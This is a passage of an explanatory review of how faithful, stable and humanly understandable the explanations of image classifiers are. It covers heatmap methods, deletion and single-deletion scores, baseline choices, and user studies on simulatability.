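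For single images, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, roughly what 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would produce, so they seem to be little more than noise. One likely reason is that altering 224 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, may hardly affect the output. The researchers used the software's default number of pixels but cut the trials from 100 to 20 to save time, so other settings might work better.

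The second faithfulness measure produced larger but inconsistent differences. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on ResNet-50 and −0.09 on MaxViT-S, even though its localization score on MaxViT-S was perfect. The differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and Nishankar and colleagues consider the result inconclusive.

Concentration scores are also hard to interpret, because they partly reflect each heatmap's resolution. Running time is the easiest property to compare. Grad-CAM took an average of 27 milliseconds per image and occlusion took 11 seconds, so 1,000 heatmaps would take about half a minute with Grad-CAM and about three hours with occlusion. Occlusion did not localize noticeably better.

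### Can one network have more stable explanations than another?

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that an auditor can't determine which of two networks has the more stable explanations without specifying the explanation method. An auditor who wants to use stability to choose between two equally accurate networks would therefore need to name the method too.

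Researchers trained three pretrained CNNs to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They first trained only each network's final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. For 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, they compared the heatmaps from before and after fine-tuning. They calculated a stability score by dividing the area both heatmaps highlight by the area at least one highlights.

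| Network | Accuracy after fine-tuning (AUC) | Stability with LayerCAM | Stability with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.995 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.998 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.998 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM that multiplies the features at each position by the gradient at that position. InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 has the most stable explanations with Grad-CAM++.

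These averages overstate the reversal because they give rare classes more weight. Tuberculosis accounts for 53% of the score but only 4% of the test images. Without the weighting, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible. Pneumonia is the only class for which the ranking of the two networks changes with the explanation method. There is stronger evidence that InceptionV3's score depends much more on the method than DenseNet201's does.

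It is also unclear whether the heatmaps should have stayed the same. During fine-tuning, InceptionV3's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.77 to 0.97, while DenseNet201's stayed at about 0.94. InceptionV3 may have learned to use better evidence even for X-rays it already classified correctly, in which case a faithful heatmap should change.

Elangovan and Ting argue that an auditor can't simply choose the best method for the network and the task, because there are no agreed criteria for this choice. They say Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging out of habit. They accept claims about stability under one named method, as long as nobody presents them as claims about the model in general.

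Shifting heatmaps can matter even when the predictions remain accurate, because doctors may lose trust in a system that highlights different parts of the lung for the same disease. This is less of a concern if only engineers use the heatmaps, to look for faults.

The third view is that different methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal and can be informative. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, and say this is why a result from one method cannot establish general stability. But the same point undermines their advice to prefer networks like DenseNet201, whose scores barely change between methods, because similar scores would not show that either explanation is right. Their evidence for this advice also comes from only two closely related methods and three CNNs.

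One paper proposes that benchmarks subtract the variance between methods from a network's average stability. With equal weights, this penalty is too small to matter. The figures in the table give InceptionV3 a score of 0.706 and DenseNet201 a score of 0.694, although the paper reports DenseNet201 ahead.

Their advice to regulators is easier to support. They want companies applying for approval of medical AI to name the explanation method and to repeat the validation if they change it. Otherwise a hospital could buy a system that passed its tests with LayerCAM and then show doctors heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, which nobody had validated.

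### Do heatmaps match where people look?

Some researchers compare heatmaps with recordings of people's eye movements. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) does this for a CNN, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, a state space model. None of the models was trained on the eye-tracking data.

The table gives two measures of agreement between the heatmaps and people's gaze. Overlap compares how the two are distributed across the image, and 1 means the distributions are identical. Correlation shows whether people looked more at the parts of the image that are brighter in the heatmap.

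| Images | Network | Explanation method | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.74 | 84.5% |
| Birds | ViT | ViTLRP | 0.54 | 0.60 | 87.6% |
| Birds | Mamba | MambaLRP | 0.34 | 0.13 | 84.3% |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.15 | 78.5% |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 0.74 | 0.35 | 78.5% |
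| Chest X-rays | ViT | ViTLRP | 0.48 | 0.16 | 81.3% |
| Chest X-rays | ViT, mostly frozen | ViTLRP | 0.65 | −0.04 | 73.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Mamba | MambaLRP | 0.82 | −0.01 | 63.6% |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.68 | 96.3% |
| Faces | ViT | ViTLRP | 0.54 | 0.46 | 97.9% |
| Faces | Mamba | MambaLRP | 0.36 | −0.11 | 97.2% |

On X-rays, Mamba's heatmaps have the highest overlap with gaze but almost no correlation with it, and Mamba is also the least accurate model. Overlap can be high without correlation when both maps are spread widely. Suppose a radiologist divides her time between the four quarters of an X-ray in shares of 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%, while the heatmap's shares are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The overlap is 0.99, but the correlation is zero. An auditor who saw only the overlap would think the model closely matched the radiologist.

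The results do not isolate the effect of architecture, because each network had its own explanation methods. On X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM, which uses masking instead of gradients, raised ResNet-50's overlap by 0.19, while the gap between ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM and the ViT was only 0.06. MambaLRP also gives negative scores to evidence against a class, and Stefani and colleagues had to set these to zero because gaze has no negative values.

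The human data have limits too. The X-ray recordings come from a single radiologist. The bird data come from 25 people with no special knowledge of birds, who had to tell similar species apart. The face data come from 20 people who looked freely at photographs, whereas the models had to classify the emotion.

A heatmap that agrees with gaze highlights areas that people also look at. This may make it seem more natural to a user, but it does not show that the model relied on those areas. Closer agreement also does not make the model better. When Stefani and colleagues kept most of the ViT's pretrained weights fixed, its overlap with gaze on X-rays rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but its accuracy fell by more than seven percentage points.

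Disagreement between heatmaps and human gaze can also be harmless. In the face images, people mostly looked at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet-50's heatmaps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. A mouth is a good clue to a smile, so the heatmaps could be faithful and the model could be using sensible evidence. In other cases, disagreement can reveal a problem that an auditor needs to see. If an X-ray classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the image, a faithful heatmap would highlight the label and score badly against the gaze of a radiologist who ignored it.

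## Can one faithfulness score rank different models fairly?

The deletion score, a widely used measure of faithfulness, cannot rank different models fairly because it depends on how confident a model is and how many parts of the input it uses. A newer score from Hesse and colleagues removes the effect of confidence by comparing ranks, but it requires some retraining of each network and tests only what happens when a single part of the image is missing. Rankings can also depend on the baseline, which is what replaces the deleted pixels. In an audit of factory inspection models, using a blur instead of zeros changed which network came first.

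### How the deletion score works

To compute a deletion score, an auditor removes pixels in the order of the attribution, highest first, and records the model's confidence in its original answer along the way. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

deletion score = ∫₀¹ P(c | image without its top fraction f of pixels) df

Here c is the class the model originally predicted, and P is its confidence in that class. If the attribution ranks the most important pixels highest, confidence falls early and the area is small, so a lower score is better. The insertion score instead starts from an image that contains only the baseline and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

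Suppose two classifiers decide whether a photograph shows a boat, and all the evidence is in three patches: the hull, the sail and the wake. In one model, these patches add 3, 2 and 1 to the log odds of "boat", which are 0 without them. In the other, each patch adds half as much. An attribution correctly ranks the hull first, the sail second and the wake third for both models.

| Patches removed | Confidence of the first model | Confidence of the second model |
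|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Hull | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| Hull and sail | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| All three | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **Deletion score** | **0.81** | **0.72** |

The second model gets the better score only because it is less confident. Dividing each curve by its starting confidence does not fix this, since the scores would still be 0.81 and 0.76. A company could exploit this by scaling down its model's outputs before they become probabilities. That would leave every decision unchanged but could improve the deletion score.

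### Perfect explanations can get different scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem besides confidence. It studies the average fall in output as the top-ranked inputs are removed, a measure closely related to the deletion score. A larger fall is better. The paper compares two linear models with four yes-or-no inputs, all set to "yes", so that both models output exactly 1.

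| Model | Weights, largest first | Output after each removal | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread out | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.75 |
| Evidence concentrated | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.90 |

The weights explain both models perfectly, but the concentrated model scores higher because its output falls sooner. An auditor may want to know how many inputs a model relies on, but that does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

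Interactions between inputs also affect the score. If either of two inputs is enough for a model, removing one doesn't change its output, but if the model needs both, removing one does. In two examples by Edin and colleagues, a model that needed only one of the inputs could score at most 0.6, while a model that needed both could reach 0.925.

The limits also vary among real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared such scores across models without adjusting for these differences.

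To fix this, they search for the best and worst orders of removal for each input, then rescale the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. Both linear models in the table would then score 1. On a dataset of news articles, rescaling changed the ranking of the models a great deal (the old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.25) but hardly changed the ranking of the explanation methods (0.90). On film reviews, it made little difference to either ranking.

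The search takes a lot of computation because even 10 words have 3.6 million possible orders. On BERT, a small language model from 2018, an approximate search took about a minute for a 100-word text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. The search had to be 200 times as wide for the news articles.

Rescaling also corrects only the ends of the scale. Suppose an attribution for the two boat classifiers wrongly ranks the sail above the hull. After rescaling, this same mistake would result in a score of 0.89 on the confident model and 0.79 on the other.

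### Removing one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by using ranks. Their in-domain single-deletion score takes six steps:

1. Train the network a little further on images, half of which have one random patch missing.
2. Divide a test image into 16 patches and replace one of them with zeros.
3. Record how far the network's output for the correct class falls, then put the patch back and repeat this for the other 15.
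4. Add up the attribution inside each patch.
5. Rank the patches by the fall in output and by their attribution, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
6. Average this correlation over all the test images.

A score of 1 means that the two rankings always match, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The scale of the output doesn't affect the score, because only the order of the falls by size matters. Removing the hull, sail or wake lowers the log odds by 3, 2 or 1 in the confident boat classifier and by 1.5, 1 or 0.5 in the other. The order is the same, so both models score 1. The two linear models with different weights would also score 1 each.

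The extra training is needed because a network that has never seen an image with a blank square may react to the square itself, not just to the loss of what was there. An earlier test called ROAR also retrained the network, but it removed the pixels that each explanation method ranked highest, so every method ended up with a different network. The missing pixels could also give away the answer. If they form the outline of a bird, for example, a network can learn to recognise the outline. Blanking out random patches during training avoids both problems.

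The score tests each patch separately, so it can miss interactions between patches. If a photograph shows two boats and either is enough for the network, removing one may change nothing, and both will look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that any explanation has to simplify the model, but it could lower the scores of networks that combine evidence in complicated ways. Ranking also gives the order of two patches of empty sky as much weight as the order of the hull and the sail, so a network that relies on only a few patches may score lower because of differences that hardly affect its output.

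### Which networks score highest?

Hesse and colleagues tested 23 explanation methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested two networks that produce their own explanations. BagNet-33 classifies small pieces of an image separately and combines the results. B-cos ResNet-50 has modified layers that make it possible to split its output into contributions from each pixel.

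| Network | Explanation | Score | Accuracy after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients with a random baseline | 0.255 | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.131 | 76.9% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built in | 0.314 | 75.8% |
| BagNet-33 | Built in | 0.797 | 68.4% |

Integrated gradients was the best general-purpose method on ResNet-50, but its ranking of the patches only loosely matched their effects. BagNet-33 did far better. Its design suits the test because the network adds up local evidence, so removing a patch mostly removes that patch's own contribution. This is a real advantage for explaining a network with a heatmap, but BagNet-33 was also more than eight percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50. B-cos ResNet-50 improved less on the test but lost only about one point of accuracy.

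Among standard networks, Hesse and colleagues found that most explanation methods scored higher on VGG-16, an older CNN, than on ResNet-50, and higher on ResNet-50 than on the transformer ViT-B/16. Scores also fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and almost every method scored lower on a wider ResNet-50 than on the standard one. Removing batch normalization, which recentres and rescales the signals between layers, raised the score of every method they tested.

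As the score fell, accuracy mostly rose, from 72.1% for VGG-16 to 82.7% for ViT-B/16. For the same gain in accuracy, extra depth lowered the score more than extra width did.

These scores measure how well current methods explain each network, so a better method, such as the corrected gradients that Mehri and colleagues proposed for transformers, could change the ranking. Hesse and colleagues included a method designed for transformers, but on ViT-B/16 it only matched integrated gradients.

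### Is the retrained network still the same network?

The score can be criticised because it applies to a retrained copy, while a hospital or factory uses the original. Hesse and colleagues checked how much the copies differed from the originals. On average, ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class differed from its copy's by 0.049, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The Grad-CAM heatmaps differed by 0.047 between original and copy and by 0.193 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Individual channels in the networks also responded to much the same images before and after retraining.

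This is reassuring for research on how design affects explanations, but less so for an audit of a particular product. The extra training deliberately changes how a network handles missing patches. When Hesse and colleagues removed the most damaging patch from each image, ResNet-50 classified 42% of the images correctly before the extra training and 54% after. They also measured similarity only for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and not for BagNet-33, which had the highest score and the largest change in accuracy, a gain of about four points.

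An auditor could run the test both with and without the extra training. If two networks rank in the same order both ways, the objection is much weaker. On ResNet-50, the two versions gave similar rankings of explanation methods (a correlation of 0.89) but different winners. Without the extra training, Grad-CAM beat integrated gradients by 0.342 to 0.261. The full test requires the network's weights and suitable training data, and the extra training took about seven hours for ResNet-50.

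### An audit of wafer inspection

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used the ordinary deletion score to audit networks that inspect silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make computer chips. A wafer map records which chips on the disc passed or failed their tests. The networks sorted these maps into nine classes, such as a ring of failures around the edge, a cluster in the centre or no pattern.

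Jia and colleagues trained four architectures three times each and paired each with the explanation method they considered natural for it. They used attention rollout for ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and Grad-CAM for DenseNet121 (a CNN), a ResNet18 with added attention modules, and Swin-Tiny (a transformer that keeps a grid of image features). They calculated deletion scores on 198 maps per training run.

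| Network and usual method | Usual method, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Usual method, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Lower is better throughout. The first column of scores averages the three training runs, and the others come from a single run.

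With the usual methods and a baseline of zero, ViT-Tiny's score is less than half that of any other network. The gap remained when Jia and colleagues considered only the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly. This makes it less likely that the gap arose just because ViT-Tiny, the least accurate network, used cruder evidence that was easier to find.

For ResNet18 and DenseNet121, removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order did about as well as removing them at random. The large gap therefore shows that one explanation worked and others mostly failed, not that ViT-Tiny itself is easier to explain.

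Jia and colleagues propose that an explanation tends to be more faithful if it is based on the parts of the network that carry information to the final decision. Attention rollout uses these parts in ViT-Tiny. When they applied Grad-CAM to the same network, it scored 0.492, again no better than random. Attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367, so combining all 12 layers also helped.

The methods also differ in resolution. Rollout produced a heatmap with 256 cells for ViT-Tiny, while Grad-CAM produced one with only four for Swin-Tiny, too few to pick out a small cluster of failed chips. Resolution can't explain the whole gap, because Grad-CAM also did badly on ViT-Tiny's fine grid.

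The methods also differ in how much of the network they explain. Grad-CAM does not account for how the earlier layers produced the feature map it uses. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found that integrated gradients located objects poorly when it explained a whole CNN, but about as well as Grad-CAM when both explained only the final layers.

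### What happened when the method or baseline changed

Jia and colleagues then used RISE to explain all four networks, and the gap almost disappeared, with scores between 0.091 and 0.130. They concluded that the original gap came mainly from the explanation methods, not the networks. This seems right, but it does not prove that the four networks are equally explainable. Deletion scores still depend on each network's confidence, and scores this close to zero leave little room for differences to show.

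RISE also has an advantage in this test because its masks set pixels to zero, as the test does. Its scores might be worse if the test used another baseline.

The networks' ranking changed when Jia and colleagues replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image. ResNet18 went from third to first, while ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny fell to the bottom. Blurring a compact cluster of failed chips can leave enough of it visible for the network to recognise. This lowers ViT-Tiny's score because its heatmaps tend to highlight small spots.

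Zero is arguably the better baseline for wafer maps because it is the value for the empty background, so it removes the evidence completely. But it also leaves holes in the middle of the wafer, which real maps do not have. A supplier that chose the baseline after seeing the results could make either ViT-Tiny or ResNet18 look the most faithful. An auditor should therefore fix and justify the baseline before running the test.

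### A second dataset gave a different order

Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of products such as carpets, metal nuts and transistors. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and only had to classify each product as defective or not. The table gives the results for 200 defective products. Overlap measures how closely each heatmap matches the true outline of the defect, and higher is better.

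| Network | Deletion score, usual method | Deletion score, RISE | Overlap with the defect, usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.13 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.10 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.14 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.24 |

ViT-Tiny went from the best deletion score to the worst, and RISE no longer brought the networks' scores closer together. For the three networks with Grad-CAM, RISE did much worse than the usual method, and finer masks did not help.

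Jia and colleagues suggest that earlier training on ImageNet may have given the networks more varied ways of recognising defects. ViT-Tiny was also less accurate than the others, and the task was different. The researchers trained each network only once on this dataset and could not separate these possible causes.

A deletion score may also depend on how the network classifies a blank image. With RISE, DenseNet121 had a deletion score of 0.938, so its confidence stayed very high even as most of the image was removed. Its insertion score, which starts from an image of zeros, was almost the same at 0.937. The network probably classifies a nearly blank image as defective. If so, removing pixels cannot lower its confidence much, and the deletion score reveals little about the explanation. An auditor can check for this by running each network on the baseline image alone.

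ViT-Tiny's heatmaps had the worst deletion score but overlapped most with the real defects, so a factory might still prefer them for showing workers where a defect is.

### Is there a neutral baseline?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to the Baseline* that the baseline can change which explanation method looks best, even for a linear model. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3. Setting each pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so the first matters more. Adding noise that darkens each pixel by 0.5 on average lowers the output by an average of 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more.

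With a baseline of zero, a pixel's importance is its weight multiplied by its value. Picard and colleagues proved that this makes integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE optimal for a linear model. With noise, importance depends only on the weight, and they concluded that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. Their proof has a small error, because the noise they describe only brightens pixels and would raise the output wherever the weight is positive. Their conclusion holds for noise that darkens pixels, as in the example.

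They also tested more than a dozen explanation methods on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with baselines that included single colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods by deletion score changed a lot with the baseline on both networks. The ranking by insertion score was more stable on the ResNet-50, but this was because about 80% of the score came from images very unlike those the network had trained on. The score therefore mostly measured how the network reacts to such images.

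A good baseline should remove information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on, but Picard and colleagues found that the usual baselines that do better at one of these do worse at the other. The networks also assigned classes with high confidence to many images that contained only a baseline, which fits what seems to have happened with DenseNet121.

Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator can give a correct explanation a low score. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, but the generator would probably replace it with more snow. The network's confidence would hardly change, so the heatmap would score badly.

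Picard and colleagues instead create an image for each network that brings the signals entering its last layer close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to familiar images. The images for nine networks looked quite different from one another. An auditor who used them would therefore replace pixels with different content for each network, hoping that the content carries no information for that network. Whether this makes scores comparable across networks has not been tested.

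The single-deletion score seems much less sensitive to the baseline. When Hesse and colleagues replaced zeros with random values, the new ranking of explanation methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. With a blur, the correlation was 0.96. This is probably because the extra training makes the baseline familiar to the network, and because the test removes only one patch in 16, whereas the deletion score continues until nothing is left.

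Hesse and colleagues checked whether the order of explanation methods changed, whereas the blur in the wafer audit changed the order of networks, so their correlations do not contradict the audit. An auditor ranking networks by the single-deletion score should therefore still try more than one baseline.

Explanations can also be tested without a baseline. Rao and colleagues arranged four images in a grid and gave each its own final classifier, so that the other three could not affect its result. Any attribution to those three must be wrong. Grad-CAM often made this mistake when another image in the grid belonged to the same class. The test finds definite errors, but it can't show whether a method ranks the pixels correctly within the right image, and it requires changes to the network.

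### Does using more metrics help?

An auditor might combine several metrics to avoid the flaws of any one. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called LATEC to test how well such metrics agree. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, on photographs, medical scans and 3D shapes, with both CNNs and transformers.

The faithfulness metrics often contradicted each other. On 2D images, one attention-based method for transformers ranked first of the 17 methods on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Occlusion ranked second on one and 16th on another. For four of the methods, metrics that were supposed to measure the same property agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. The metrics disagreed about equally for all the architectures, so an auditor can't avoid the problem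 by choosing a particular kind of network.

Klein and colleagues wrote that raw scores "have no semantic meaning" and used ranks instead. For each metric, they took each explanation method's median score on every combination of network and dataset, averaged these medians, and ranked the methods. They reported each method's average rank and how much its rank varied between metrics. Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, was the best overall for faithfulness and stability.

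This is a sensible way to choose an explanation method, and the spread of ranks shows when a result depends on the metric. It does not help an auditor compare models, because a method can come first on two networks and still explain one much better than the other. An auditor could instead rank the networks on each metric and look for an order that most metrics support. But if most of those metrics are biased towards less confident networks, the order they support would have the same bias.

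## Do people understand some kinds of model better than others?

People are better at working out what a small decision tree will output than what a logistic regression or a tiny neural network will. But that advantage can disappear when they see a summary of each model's behaviour instead of having to calculate its output. Among vision models, newer and more accurate networks are no easier to understand than one from 2014, and may be harder. Most of the evidence comes from paid online workers, not auditors.

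### How researchers test understanding

Four kinds of task are common:

- **Predicting the output:** participants see an input and work out what the model will do with it. This tests simulatability.
- **Predicting a change:** participants who have already worked through one input judge what the model will do after a small change to it.
- **Spotting errors:** participants look for a model's mistakes or choose the more accurate of two models.
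- **Matching a unit to images:** a unit is a small component of a network, such as one filter in a CNN. Participants see images that activate it strongly and pick out a new image that will do the same.

In the first task, the right answer is whatever the model predicts, even if the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a bird classifier and counted how often people matched the model's prediction separately from how often they named the right bird, because someone who knows birds well can name the right one without understanding the model.

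People can also guess many outputs without an explanation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) subtracts those guesses:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Suppose people given an explanation correctly predict 85% of one model's outputs and 70% of another's, but would predict 80% and 50% without it. The explanation adds 5 percentage points for the first model and 20 for the second, although the first has the higher raw score.

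### Running a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with a few hidden units. The inputs had names such as "a" and "b" so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

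Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add. They then had to predict the answer after a small change to one input. They could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones.

| Model | Output correct | Changed output correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
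| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Random guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the third. The tree was clearly the easiest. Scores for the logistic regression and the network did not differ significantly on the first task, but on the second task participants did no better than chance with the network. Some participants needed more than half an hour to work through the network.

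Part of the tree's advantage may come from the presentation, since following arrows is easier than doing arithmetic. Accuracy fell for trees as the number of operations rose, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regressions or neural networks. The networks also always needed more operations than the logistic regressions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of model family. These results give some support for using countable complexity measures on trees, but little for using them to compare model families.

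Slack and colleagues treat these tasks as a minimum standard. Their example is a defence lawyer who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct and argue about how small changes would affect it. No lawyer could do this by hand for a network with millions of weights.

### Predicting a model from a summary

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested people who might use such systems at work. In one study, 168 participants from schools saw models that predict whether a student will fail the final year. In the other, 168 participants from the real-estate industry saw models that predict whether a house is worth at least $645,000.

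Each participant used one readable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest). For both models, participants learned which features mattered most overall. For the readable model, they also saw the tree's diagram or the regression's formula. For the forest, only some participants also saw a SHAP chart of the individual case.

Participants had to predict the model's output for one student or house, and to name the feature that mattered most to the model overall. In both studies, their performance on each task did not differ significantly between the readable models and the black boxes. They also rated the readable models as more confusing.

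People can predict a forest's output as well as a tree's when the forest comes with a suitable explanation, but the evidence is mixed on whether they can do so without one. In Bell and colleagues' housing study, people predicted the forest significantly less well than the tree without SHAP, and about as well with it. In the education study, none of the other models differed significantly from the tree on this task. These results support a narrower conclusion than Bell and colleagues drew, which was that black boxes may be as explainable to users as readable models.

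The tree did worst on the second task. Of the 76 people who saw it in the housing study, 30 named the size of the living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house's grade. Of the 84 who saw the linear formula, 71 named the grade. Bell and colleagues found that people often picked the feature at the top of the tree or at one of its ends, although the information about feature importance indicated a different one. As with the second lender's tree, a feature's position in the diagram need not reflect its importance.

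The question also confused some people. They saw one case but had to name the most important feature for the whole model, and some named the most important one for that case instead.

These results are compatible with those of Slack and colleagues, whose participants had to carry out a model's calculations. Bell's participants only had to anticipate the result, which people can often do without knowing how a system works. That ability may be enough for a teacher deciding whom to tutor, but an auditor looking for the unusual cases in which a model fails would probably need more.

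### Choosing the more accurate model

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether feature attributions help people recognise a bad model. They showed 796 online workers bar charts of the features behind two models' price predictions for Airbnb listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Both models predicted prices for New York listings, where the Los Angeles model was less accurate, and participants had to choose the better model.

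Some participants saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, two types of linear model. Others saw SHAP values for a black-box model, and a control group saw bars of random length.

| What the bars showed | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

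The eight extra features were mostly categorical. Ridge regression had the best result without them and the worst with them, so the simpler model was not reliably easier to judge.

In the last column, people shown random bars scored 60%, even though the bars contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which would have been right in six of the ten comparisons. SHAP's real advantage in that column may therefore be about 9 points, rather than the 20 it appears to have over random guessing. An auditor who runs such a test needs a control group for each model.

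### Matching images to units

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people understand the units of larger and newer networks better. In each trial, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

The experiment covered 767 units from nine networks, including CNNs and transformers. The networks range in size from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

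People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and no newer network beat GoogLeNet. Computer-generated images designed to activate a unit helped people less than real photographs did.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with new images that produced slightly less extreme activations, and scores fell sharply. People could recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly but were poor at predicting how it responded to others.

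The test also has a flaw that affects comparisons between networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images that activated the unit only moderately and so revealed little about it. Participants could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer, so they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the transformer ViT-B/32, rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

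In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, which reversed the ranking and put the transformer about 3 points ahead. If the scores are instead calculated as a share of the possible improvement above each baseline, both networks score about 57%, so it seems safest to treat them as tied.

### A test without a wrong image to rule out

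Colin and colleagues then designed two tests in which elimination does not help. They first used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's mixed internal signals into features that should each stand for one concept. After seeing examples of a feature, participants either clicked where it would appear in a new image or described it in words. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Vision transformer | What it learned from | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Confidence in descriptions (out of 5) |
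|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and adapt to many tasks. All four scored lower than ViT-B, which is the same size as they are. Since all six networks are transformers, the 15-point gap between ViT-B and DINOv2 can't be due to model family. An auditor who knows only a network's family therefore knows little about how well people will understand its features.

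People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score. Asking users whether they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

Features that responded to a small area of an image were easier to understand. But features were not significantly easier to understand in networks that focused on the same regions as people, which is another reason not to treat agreement with human gaze as a measure of interpretability.

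The clicking test still depends on an explanation method, because it used RISE heatmaps to decide which clicks were correct. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different method, the networks ranked in broadly the same order.

### Replacing people with a similarity score

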